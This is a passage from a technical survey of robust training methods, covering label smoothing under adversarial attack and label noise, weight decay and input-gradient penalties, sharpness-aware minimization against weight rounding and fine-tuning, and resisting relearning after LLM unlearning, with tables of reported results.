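| 18 restarts with changing target classes | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| 100 steps of adaptive size | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| 20 restarts from varied starting points | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| PGD images made for an ordinary network | 8.2% | 85.2% |

The last row shows that the smoothed network's true accuracy under attack is at most 8.2%, because an attacker can always reuse images made for an ordinary network. Standard PGD therefore overstates its robustness when it puts the network more than 20 percentage points ahead of adversarial training. Another warning sign is that a single attack step lowers accuracy more than 20 steps do.

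Fu and colleagues think that weak attacks fail on smoothed networks because the gradients often point in the wrong direction, which leaves the attack stuck in a poor local solution. Larger steps, more restarts and more distant starting points all help it escape, while replacing the cross-entropy with the score gap as the attack's objective barely helps. They say they have not found out why smoothing has this effect on the network. A common alternative explanation is that smoothing makes the gradients small. The scores did shrink, from a range of about −5 to 15 without smoothing to about −0.08 to 0.7 at a factor of 0.9, but FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so small gradients alone shouldn't stop them unless the entries round to zero.

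Smoothing can also do harm when combined with adversarial training. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) used a separate classifier to label a large set of additional images. Smoothing those labels reduced robustness to input attacks, although it should have offset the classifier's mistakes. The strength of smoothing had no clear relation to the result.

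Label smoothing also did little against ordinary shifts in experiments by Hanselle and colleagues. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error was 25.8% with smoothing tuned on clean images and 25.1% without it. For the reward model, smoothing cut the error by only one percentage point, to 48.0%, far less than Gaussian input noise did. Smoothing did improve calibration in both tasks.

### Wrong labels in the training data

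Smoothing has worked better against mistakes in the training labels, even though it adds label noise to data that already contain some. Backward correction, a standard remedy for noisy labels, subtracts a multiple of the average loss over all classes, whereas smoothing adds one. If the assumed noise rate is right, the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average. Forward correction instead applies the assumed noise to the model's predictions before comparing them with the labels.

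Lukasik and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones and measured accuracy on clean test data. All the methods in the table use α = 0.1. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Smoothing | Forward correction | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
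| CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| ImageNet | 70.9% | 71.1% | 73.0% | not tested |

Stronger settings helped on the two smaller datasets, and forward correction was generally the most accurate method when α was large. On ImageNet, label smoothing's accuracy peaked at 71.6% with α = 0.2 and fell below that of ordinary training at α = 0.6.

Label smoothing with α = 0.2 raised the share of mislabelled CIFAR-100 training images that the network assigned to their true class from 39.9% to 53.0%, and lowered the share that it assigned to the wrong recorded class from 17.9% to 8.3%. It also made calibration worse, though α = 0.1 improved calibration slightly.

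The worst-label derivation doesn't explain these gains, because its opponent changes labels after the model is fixed, while these errors were in the data from the start. Lukasik and colleagues point to shrinkage instead. For linear models, the penalty that smoothing adds is smallest when all the weights are zero, so it acts somewhat like an l2 penalty. In a simulation with 5% of the negative examples mislabelled as positive, the errors moved the boundary towards the negative class. Smoothing and an explicit l2 penalty each moved it back towards the best position. They leave the exact relation between smoothing and shrinkage open.

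The best choice also depends on the noise. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) finds that smoothing can generalize better than loss correction for inputs that appear only a few times. If an input appears once with a wrong label, loss correction memorizes the mistake, while smoothing still gives the other classes some probability. *To Smooth or Not?* (Wei et al., 2022) proves that negative smoothing is more beneficial at high noise rates. It uses a negative α, which raises the target for the observed class above 1 and pushes the others below 0. These targets aren't probabilities, so they lie outside the uncertainty set, and they reward larger score gaps.

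Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, prove that a modified form of label smoothing is more robust when the model has the wrong form for the data. The modified method smooths the predicted probabilities as well as the labels. The proof is not evidence that plain smoothing has the same robustness, because the modification puts a ceiling on the loss that plain smoothing lacks. With two classes and α = 0.1 spread over both, the modified loss on a single example cannot exceed about 2.85. When the model has the right form, the modified method needs more data than ordinary logistic regression. In their neural-network experiment, plain smoothing did worse than the modified version, which does not shrink the scores.

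### Reconstructing the training data

In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a trained classifier to reconstruct what a class looks like, such as the face of a person the classifier can identify. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, found that label smoothing makes these attacks more effective. They judged success by whether a separate classifier recognized the right person in the reconstructed images.

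Struppek and colleagues ran one attack on each network, with 50 reconstructions per person. For a network trained on 1,000 celebrities from the CelebA dataset, smoothing with α = 0.1 raised the attack's success rate from 81.8% to 92.9%. Test accuracy also rose, from 87.1% to 95.1%, so part of the extra leakage may come from a better classifier. Negative smoothing with α = −0.05 cut the success rate to 26.4% and test accuracy to 83.6%. On FaceScrub, a set of 530 people, positive smoothing raised the success rate only from 94.3% to 95.2%, but negative smoothing lowered it to 14.3%.

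A two-dimensional example suggests that limiting a network's confidence away from the training data helps an attacker find the training examples. A network trained on hard labels was confident almost everywhere, so an attack that maximized its confidence stopped 3.23 units from the nearest training example. With positive smoothing, the network was highly confident only near the training data, and the same attack stopped 0.65 units away.

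## Weight decay and gradient penalties in deep networks

In a linear model, each weight is the rate at which the score changes with one input feature, so a penalty on the norm of the weights limits how much a small perturbation can change the score. A deep network's sensitivity varies from one input to the next and depends on all the layers together. Weight decay affects this sensitivity only indirectly, through the weights. A gradient penalty penalizes it directly, but only at the training examples.

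### The product of layer norms

Consider a network that alternates weight matrices W₁, …, W_L with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. A matrix stretches a change in its input by at most its spectral norm σ(W), and a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. Applying both facts layer by layer gives

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(W_L) × ‖δ‖₂

for every input and every radius. The two sides are equal only if the change that leaves each layer points in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

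In trained networks, the directions that successive layers stretch most need not line up, so multiplying the layers' spectral norms can overestimate the network's sensitivity, and the error compounds with depth. Suppose the odd layers double the first of two numbers and halve the second, and the even layers do the reverse. Every layer has a spectral norm of 2, but each pair of layers leaves both numbers unchanged.

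| Layers | Bound on the stretch | Largest actual stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 |

Weight decay gives an even looser bound, because it penalizes the sum of squared weights instead of the spectral norms. If the squared weights of L layers add up to S, the product of the spectral norms is at most (S/L)^(L/2). Ten layers of 100-by-100 rotation matrices have S = 1,000, so this bound is 10 billion, although the actual product is 1, since rotations preserve length. For a deep network, weight decay therefore gives only an upper bound on the damage from a perturbation. It is not equivalent to robust optimization, and its strength doesn't determine a perturbation radius.

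A bound of this kind can still certify a prediction. If a network's scores change by at most K per unit of l2 distance, and the highest score leads the next by a margin g, no l2 perturbation smaller than g/(√2K) can change the predicted class. The √2 allows for two scores moving in opposite directions. In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, Abuduweili and Liu (2024) estimate K for networks without normalization layers and find that, with L layers, it is proportional to the Lth power of the scale of the weights. Shrinking every weight in a ten-layer network by 10% therefore cuts K by about 65%. In their tests, networks with smaller weights were generally more robust.

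However, part of that reduction doesn't make the network more robust. In a ten-layer ReLU network without bias terms, making every weight 10% smaller also cuts every score by 65%, so the certified radius stays the same. Weight decay improves robustness only if it does more than rescale the network.

Yoshida and Miyato take a more direct approach and penalize the squared spectral norm of each layer. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) tested this penalty on CIFAR-10 image classifiers in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. It had almost no effect on how strongly the networks amplified changes to test images, and it added little robustness. Roth et al. point out that a global bound must also hold in the empty regions between classes, where a good classifier has to change sharply. Their networks also used batch normalization, which may be another reason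 the penalty had so little effect.

### Layers whose scale doesn't matter

Batch normalization takes a unit's values over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the unit's incoming weights are halved, its values become 0.5, 1 and 1.5, but the normalized values stay the same.

The loss therefore depends only on the direction of these weights, so weight decay can shrink them to a hundredth of their size without changing any prediction or the effect of any attack. (Software adds a small constant to the normalization denominator, so this fails for extremely small weights.) The layer-norm bound doesn't contradict this, because normalization also stretches changes. Halving the weights halves σ(W) but doubles the factor by which normalization multiplies the result.

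*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that when training limited the spectral norm of the convolutional layers, lower limits were accompanied by larger norms in the batch normalization layers. Limiting the spectral norm of each convolution together with the normalization that follows it avoided the problem and made the model more robust without loss of accuracy.

A network can be extremely sensitive even when every weight matrix is strictly controlled. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove that a batch-normalized network's sensitivity can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix is a rotation or reflection and there are no nonlinear activations. Their proof uses two almost identical batches. One has no variation in some direction, and the other has a little. Normalization repeatedly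 enlarges this variation in the second batch but can't create any in the first, so the outputs end up far apart.

The proof shows that such weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. It also predicts which noise should do the most harm, and Soleymani and colleagues tested this prediction on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. Treating each image as a matrix, they found that noise that added new directions of variation reduced accuracy much more than noise of the same level built from directions already present.

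Weight decay keeps its ordinary effect on layers without this invariance, such as the final layer that produces the scores, but it shrinks these layers least. In an experiment in *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) with four strengths of weight decay, the norms of two scale-invariant layers fell far more than that of the output layer. This is probably because shrinking the output weights raises the training loss, which counteracts the decay, whereas the loss does not depend on the norms of the other two layers.

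### What weight decay does instead

Weight decay changes how fast a normalized layer learns by shrinking its weights. A step of a given length turns a short weight vector through a larger angle than a long one. The gradient of a scale-invariant loss also grows as the weights shrink, in proportion to 1/‖w‖. Together, these effects make the effective learning rate η/‖w‖², where η is the nominal learning rate, so halving the weights makes them turn four times as fast.

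The gradient of such a loss is always perpendicular to the weights, so each step makes them slightly longer. A step that turns them by a small angle a (in radians) lengthens them by a factor of about 1 + a²/2, while weight decay of strength λ shortens them by a factor of 1 − ηλ. The two balance when

a = √(2ηλ)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, the weights turn by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, per step. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, derive the exact version of this law, which also covers changing learning rates. In a regression model they solve completely, the balance is unstable, and with constant settings the weights keep cycling around it. The law does not involve input perturbations.

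Weight decay also evens out learning across the network, because the balancing angle is the same for every normalized layer. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) shows that the ratio of gradient size to weight size converges to the same value in all these layers, so a single learning rate suits them all.

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that weight decay works by changing the course of training, even where layers are not scale-invariant. They trained image classifiers with different learning rates and found runs that ended with the same training loss and weight norm but different test errors, which the size of the penalty can't explain. Test error depended on the product of the learning rate η and the weight decay coefficient λ. The best value of this product was near 0.005 on Tiny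 ImageNet.

They argue that weight decay with a large learning rate stops the training loss from reaching zero, so random differences between batches keep disturbing the weights. They conjecture that this noise acts like a penalty on the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights, and measured sensitivity did fall as ηλ rose. But a network that is insensitive to changes in its weights can still be sensitive to changes in its inputs.

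For language models that see each text only once, D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay had no regularizing effect. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and measured how weight decay changed its effective learning rate. A second model without weight decay, but with a learning-rate schedule adjusted to match, had the same loss throughout training. The losses matched only in 32-bit arithmetic. In the 16-bit format that most developers use, the run without weight decay diverged, so weight decay also helps keep training stable.

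They go further in their abstract, calling weight decay "never useful as an explicit regularizer", which is probably too strong. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared standard one-billion-parameter language models trained with and without it. Weight decay brought no benefit when the models made one pass over 96 billion tokens, but removing it severely worsened validation loss when they made 96 passes over one billion tokens. Han and colleagues also report that stronger weight decay in pretraining reduced overfitting and produced models that gained more from later finetuning. These results are good reasons to use weight decay, but they concern ordinary data and don't establish an attack radius that weight decay defends against.

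### Penalizing the input gradient

A gradient penalty starts from the attack instead of the weights. A small change δ to an input raises the loss by about ∇ℓ(x)·δ, so an attack of radius ε raises it by about ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗, the first-order estimate from earlier. Replacing the inner maximum of adversarial training with this estimate gives the objective

average loss + ε × average of ‖∇ℓ(xᵢ)‖∗

For l-infinity attacks, the penalty is the l1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. The one-step adversarial training of Shaham and colleagues uses the same linear approximation to choose the perturbation, but then evaluates the loss at the perturbed input. A gradient penalty depends only on the slope at the original input.

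Take a single input and suppose that the loss at a distance δ from a training example is

0.5 + 0.2δ + δ² − δ³

The slope at the example is 0.2, so the penalized loss is 0.5 + 0.2ε. The gradient points towards positive δ.

| Radius | Penalized loss | Loss at the point the gradient indicates | True worst loss | Worst point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.529 | 0.529 | +0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.623 | 0.623 | +0.3 |
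| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.725 | 0.775 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.30 | −1 |

At small radii, the estimate is slightly low. By a radius of 0.5, the worst point has moved to the other side of the example, and at a radius of 1, the estimate misses most of the increase in loss. A step along the gradient to the edge of the allowed range would seem to confirm the estimate of 0.70. Training could also remove the slope without removing the curvature. Without the 0.2δ term, the penalty would be zero at every radius, but the worst loss at a radius of 1 would rise to 2.5.

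### Adversarial training as an operator norm penalty

Roth and colleagues connect adversarial training to the operator norm of the network's Jacobian. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of rates at which each of the network's scores changes with each input value. Its operator norm is the largest change in the scores that an input change of size 1 could cause if these rates stayed constant. Unlike the product of layer norms, it measures the sensitivity of the whole network near one example.

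A ReLU network is exactly linear in the region around an input where no unit switches on or off. If the attack cannot leave that region,

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ = ε × (operator norm of J(x))

Training against an opponent who tries to move the scores as far as possible is then equivalent to penalizing the operator norm. Roth and colleagues prove that the usual iterative attack computes this norm, under four conditions:

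- The whole ball of permitted changes lies inside one linear region.
- The attack's step size is infinite, so that each step discards the previous position and follows only the newest gradient.
- The attack maximizes the distance between the clean and the attacked scores, not the cross-entropy loss.
- The norms for inputs and scores are l1, l2 or l-infinity.

Under these conditions, the attack is the power method, which finds a matrix's largest singular value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. Suppose J multiplies changes to the first input by 3 and changes to the second by 1, and the l2 radius is 0.1. The scores can then move by at most 0.3. If the loss weights the two scores in the ratio 1 to 3, its input gradient is proportional to (3, 3), and a step in that direction moves the scores by 0.224. A second round starts from that movement, steps in the direction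 (9, 1) and moves the scores by 0.298.

They argue against gradient penalties on the grounds that the input gradient corresponds to a single round, which generally doesn't find the most sensitive direction, so a network with small gradients can remain vulnerable to attacks that take many steps. This argument has a gap, because the change that moves the scores most is not necessarily the most harmful one. In the example, if the loss does weight the scores 1 to 3, (3, 3) is already the small change that raises the loss fastest.

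In experiments on CIFAR-10, penalizing the largest singular value of the Jacobian at each training example gave the same accuracy under ten-step attacks as adversarial training. The penalty strengths were set so that all methods were equally accurate on clean images. Networks trained either way stayed nearly linear over the whole training radius, so the match held well beyond a single linear region. The method takes as much computation as adversarial training, and the comparison did not include a network trained with a gradient penalty.

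### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*) ran that test on a large scale. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained Swin transformer, a modern image classifier, for 100 more epochs on unaltered images with an l1 gradient penalty. The attack radius was 4/255 in l-infinity. They weighted the ordinary loss by 0.8 and the first-order estimate of the attack's damage by 1.2, which to first order corresponds to a radius of 6/255.

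The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that includes one that does not use gradients. The adversarially trained network started from the same point and trained against three-step attacks.

| Training | No attack | Radius 1/255 | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
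| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, in 63% of the computing time per batch. The gap grows with the radius, from 0.42 to 4.54 percentage points, as one would expect from a first-order approximation. (Adversarial training at a smaller radius might have widened the gap at 1/255 and 2/255.)

Weak attacks don't seem to explain the result. Doubling the number of attack steps raised the success rate by only 0.02 points. Accuracy was 63.59% on images made to fool the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% under a direct 100-step attack. With label smoothing, by contrast, images made for another network lowered accuracy far more than a direct attack did.

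Earlier gradient penalties did much worse, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute to the activation function. They trained a ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier, with ReLU and with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape.

| Training and activation | No attack | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty, GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
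| Adversarial, ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial, GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |

Reducing a gradient penalty requires the derivative of the gradient itself. With ReLU, the gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, and this derivative does not capture the jump. Smooth activations remove the jumps. Even in smooth networks, accuracy with the penalty collapsed unless training used an adaptive optimizer and a low initial learning rate.

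In the transformer, the penalty reduced the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. The average curvature at clean images was about a million after ordinary training, 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 after adversarial training. This helps to explain why a penalty computed only at clean images can defend against iterative attacks. Farther from these images, along the direction of an attack, both the gradient and the curvature grew faster in the penalized network than in the adversarially trained one. The one-dimensional example illustrates this weakness.

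Single-step adversarial training has the same first-order approximation as the gradient penalty, but unlike the penalty, it failed against multi-step attacks. After 57 epochs, one such network had 52% accuracy under single-step attacks and 9.78% under 100-step attacks. It had probably learned to lower the loss only at the point that the single step reaches. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and a radius of 8/255, the gradient penalty again came close to adversarial training in robust accuracy (39.60% against 42.05%) and was 8 points more accurate on clean images.

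These results are evidence against the general claim that gradient penalties can't withstand iterative attacks, but not against Roth and colleagues' analysis of ReLU networks. They also don't show that the penalty guarantees robustness, because AutoAttack can miss harmful perturbations.

### Training that ends at fragile networks

For linear classifiers, gradient descent without a penalty finds the classifier most robust to l2 changes. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that this guarantee can fail even with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Training still favours small weights for a given score on the training examples, but small weights no longer imply a large distance to the decision boundary.

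One of their examples has 10,000 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions. Input i has the value 100 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and half the inputs are labeled positive. Two networks each use one hidden unit per training input, with output weight +1 or −1, and both give every training input a score of 1 for its correct class.

| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit i computes | ReLU(0.02xᵢ − 1) | ReLU(0.01xᵢ) |
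| Sum of squared weights | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| l2 change needed to flip a label | at least 50 | less than 3 |

In the robust network, the threshold of −1 keeps each unit inactive unless its own input value is large. The fragile network has no thresholds, so a tiny change to many positions activates thousands of units of the opposite class, and their small contributions add up.

The theorem covers training with the exponential or logistic loss and infinitesimal steps. It assumes that the inputs have length √d in d dimensions, are nearly perpendicular and are few enough relative to d, and that neither class is too small. If training classifies all the examples correctly and continues indefinitely, the network it approaches is fragile, whatever its width or starting weights. When the number of examples is proportional to d and their inner products stay bounded, a change of constant size flips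 the network's prediction on every training example, while a sufficiently wide robust network would withstand changes of size proportional to √d. The changes all lie along one direction, with opposite signs for the two classes. This direction depends only on the training data, so it also causes errors in other networks of this kind trained on the same data.

In simulations with up to 1,000 dimensions and random labels, the effect persisted with far more examples than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the examples had scores close to the smallest in the training set, and small perturbations along one direction flipped the predictions for all of them. Networks with 100 and 8,000 hidden units were about equally fragile. The result doesn't cover deeper networks or data with tight clusters.

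Weight decay and a gradient penalty would both favour the fragile network in the example. Its squared weights add up to half as much as the robust network's, and its gradient is smaller at the training inputs. At each training input, only that input's own unit is active, and the score changes at a rate of 0.01 in the fragile network and 0.02 in the robust one. The fragile network's other units are exactly at their ReLU thresholds, where software conventionally sets the slope to zero. Adversarial training with an l2 radius of 3 would expose the difference in robustness, because it evaluates the loss at perturbed inputs where those units have switched on.

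## Sharpness-aware minimization and changes to the weights

Developers often alter a model after training it, for example by rounding its weights to save memory or by fine-tuning it on new data. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains against an opponent who changes the weights instead of the inputs or labels. Foret and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to improve accuracy on new data, on the theory that models generalize better when the loss stays low all around the trained weights. The objective is

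min over θ of max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ)

The uncertainty set is a ball of radius ρ around the weights. The opponent chooses a single weight perturbation δ, which affects the predictions on every training example at once. The objective defines the uncertainty set, so there is no need to derive it, but the algorithm only approximates the maximum loss over it.

### The two-step algorithm

SAM repeats two steps:

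1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at θ and move a distance ρ along it, to θ + ρg/‖g‖₂.
2. Compute the gradient at this new point, go back to θ, and update θ with the second gradient.

The two gradients roughly double the cost of training. To first order, the worst-case loss is

L(θ) + ρ‖∇L(θ)‖₂

The penalty ρ‖∇L(θ)‖₂ is like the input-gradient penalty, but it uses the gradient with respect to the weights. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) proves that it differs from the true worst-case increase in loss by at most βρ²/2, where β is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes within the ball of radius ρ around θ.

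Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the loss is ½(a² + 10b²). At a = 1 and b = 0.1, the loss is 0.55 and the gradient is (1, 1).

| Radius | First-order estimate | Loss after one ascent step | True worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.691 | 0.719 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 4.71 | 6.60 |

The ascent step misses the worst point because it moves a and b equally, while the loss curves more steeply along b. At a radius of 0.1, the worst change lies at 61 degrees from the a axis, and the gradient lies at 45 degrees. The second gradient, (1.07, 1.71), lies at 58 degrees, so a step against it leads more directly away from the worst point. In *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Chen and Zhou (2026) propose that this is why SAM works, and they prove a version of the claim for quadratic losses.

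In an image classifier, however, they found that the second gradient often pointed poorly towards the worst point, and that how well it did so varied widely during training. Taking more ascent steps can make the direction worse, because the last gradient is computed at a distant point but SAM applies it at θ. Chen and Zhou instead measure the loss in several directions at the edge of the neighbourhood, which improved accuracy with little extra computation.

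Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* that the gradient norm dominates SAM's objective for most of training, and that curvature matters only late, when the gradients are small. At an exact minimum, where the gradient is zero, the worst-case increase in loss for a small radius ρ is ½ρ² times the largest curvature. Their variant fixes the estimated rise in loss, σ, and sets the radius to about σ/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient. The radius then grows as the gradient shrinks, up to a cap, so it no longer describes a fixed threat model.

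The direction of the change matters as well as its size. *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (Han, Kleesiek and Kamp, 2026) replaced SAM's ascent step with a random step of the same length. On CIFAR-10, this gave a validation accuracy of 76.5%, compared with 80.5% for SAM and 76.7% for ordinary training. Random noise at a well-chosen scale reached 80.1%, but training accuracy fell to 95.7%. Penalties on the curvature of the final layer also fell short of SAM, and Han and colleagues conclude that part of SAM's mechanism remains unexplained.

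### When rescaling changes the ball

Suppose a network computes v × ReLU(u × x), with u = v = 1. Changing the weights to u = 10 and v = 0.1 leaves the output the same for every input. For x = 1, an opponent who can move the weights a total distance of up to 0.1 can raise the first network's output from 1 to about 1.15. In the second network, the same opponent can double the output by adding 0.1 to v, or reduce it to zero by subtracting 0.1. The two networks have the same loss before the weights are perturbed, but their worst-case losses are very different.

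Adaptive SAM measures each change relative to the size of the weight. As Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) explain in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, the constraint becomes

√(Σⱼ (δⱼ/(|wⱼ| + η))²) ≤ ρ

where η is a small constant, 0.01 in their experiments. If η is negligible, the opponent can raise the output of either network to 1.15 and no further.

Plain SAM has a similar problem with batch normalization. Weight decay can shrink a normalized layer's weights without changing any prediction, but if they halve, a fixed radius allows changes twice as large relative to them. Pruning, which permanently sets many weights to zero, has the opposite effect. Ueno and colleagues calculate that removing 90% of the weights cuts the average change per original weight to about a third, and they enlarge the radius to compensate.

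Each layer can also have its own limit. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version by Zhong and colleagues that limits the spectral norm of the change to each weight matrix. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the change can have an l2 length of up to about 32 times that limit.

### Rounding and fine-tuning

Rounding moves each weight by at most half the gap between permitted values, so an l-infinity ball describes the change best. But if rounding moves each of a billion weights by 0.001, the total change has an l2 length of about 32, more than 600 times a typical SAM radius of 0.05. Rounding a large model to a few bits therefore usually moves the weights far outside SAM's l2 ball.

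SAM can still help against rounding, because rounding errors aren't chosen to raise the loss. Near a minimum, a random change of length R raises the loss by about ½R² times the average curvature over all directions, as long as the loss stays roughly quadratic. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier theory that SAM reduces this average curvature when it uses one example at a time, and the largest curvature when it uses the whole training set. Training with small batches, as they did, should therefore protect better against rounding than against a worst-case attack on the weights.

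Researchers took OLMo-2-1B, a language model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either SAM or the standard recipe. The SAM model scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks, 42.9 against 43.2, but it lost 40% less performance than the standard model when their weights were rounded to 4 bits. In smaller models, SAM also reduced the damage from Gaussian noise in the weights.

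*Train Flat, Then Compress* (2022) had already found a similar effect in BERT, an older language model. At 8 bits, BERT kept more of its accuracy when it had been fine-tuned with SAM than with Adam. On some tasks, simply rounding the SAM version gave accuracy equal or close to that of models trained to account for rounding.

Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that helps on the new data, which may or may not harm what the model learned before. If the original gradient is small, Watts and colleagues estimate the rise in the original loss as

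½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in the direction of fine-tuning)

In the 60-million-parameter models, this estimate usually exceeded the actual damage, and SAM lowered the curvature in the relevant direction. After training on two mathematics datasets and one general instruction dataset, the SAM version of the 1B model had forgotten 31%, 22% and 35% less, respectively, than the standard version. SAM did not reduce forgetting after training on a music dataset.

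Higher learning rates and a shorter final phase of learning-rate decay also reduced forgetting and rounding damage in the smaller models, without any min-max objective. Lower curvature therefore explains these gains better than whether the weight changes fall within SAM's uncertainty set. Watts and colleagues note that low curvature guarantees nothing once the weights move too far for the quadratic approximation to hold. By contrast, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that large models have wide regions of low loss, which ordinary fine-tuning tends not to leave.

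### Keeping removed knowledge removed

Unlearning methods try to remove private or dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Later fine-tuning on a few examples of the removed material can bring much of it back. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat this fine-tuning as an attack on the weights and minimize

max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of forget loss(θ + δ) + λ × retain loss(θ)

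The forget loss is high when the model still has the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss is high when it has lost useful abilities. The opponent affects only the forget loss.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model with ρ = 0.01. The table gives the share of questions about the removed subject that the model answered wrongly, so higher is better. Guessing would score 0.75 because each question has four options. All the variants build on the same unlearning method. One replaces the worst-case change to the weights with random noise, and another uses the first-order penalty on the weight gradient.

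| Later fine-tuning | Standard | SAM | Random noise | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 20 examples, one pass | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 20 examples, three passes | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 60 examples, one pass | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

SAM did best each time, but it lowered the score on a general knowledge test by two percentage points. A radius of 0.001 gave little protection, and a radius of 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. But with 60 examples, most of the protection was gone.

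A fine-tuning run can leave the ball almost immediately. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, Adam's first step moves each weight by about 10⁻⁵. Over 7 billion weights, the step has a length of 0.84, or 84 times the radius. The benefit must therefore come from a smoother loss well beyond the ball, where SAM's guarantee does not apply, so it is unsurprising that the benefit fades as fine-tuning continues.

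The ball may also cover the wrong weights. One unlearning method that Fan and colleagues tested updates only three layers, while the attacker can change all of them. Even with SAM, it was less robust than the method in the table, which they attribute to this mismatch. More generally, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that moving a model far from its original weights doesn't make unlearning last unless the change falls on the weights that matter for the removed knowledge.

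Results for image classifiers are also mostly favourable. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) retrained unlearned CIFAR-100 models on the forgotten images for one epoch. Adaptive SAM cut the regained accuracy from 13.1 to 8.3 percentage points with one unlearning method, but made almost no difference with another, at a higher learning rate (13.0 points with it and 12.8 without).

### From weight changes to input changes

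The first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the result changes by Wδ. The following change to the weights has exactly the same effect on that input:

E = (Wδ)xᵀ/‖x‖₂²

because Ex = Wδ. Its l2 length is ‖Wδ‖₂/‖x‖₂. With W = (3, 4), x = (1, 1) and δ = (0.06, 0.08), the output moves by 0.5, and adding 0.25 to each weight moves it by the same amount. An input change of length 0.1 thus corresponds to a weight change of length 0.35.

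Resistance to weight changes of length 0.35 does not guarantee resistance to this attack. E depends on x, so an attacker who alters every input needs a different E for each, while SAM's opponent must use one δ for all of them. SAM also limits only the average loss. If the worst-case average over 10,000 examples is 0.01, a single example could still have a loss of 100.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, carry the argument to deep networks by applying it to the final layer of weights, w. Let φ(x) be the features that enter this layer. Suppose φ stretches input changes by at most a factor L, and every feature vector has length at least r. For a model at a minimum, an l2 input change of size δ then raises the loss by at most

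δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³)

where k and m are the dimensions of the final layer and κ is its relative sharpness, the squared norm of w times the total curvature of the loss with respect to w. Making the model flatter shrinks only the first term. The factor L⁶ in the second is a million when L is 10, and Walter and colleagues don't intend the bound as a practical guarantee.

For the cross-entropy loss, κ has a simple form:

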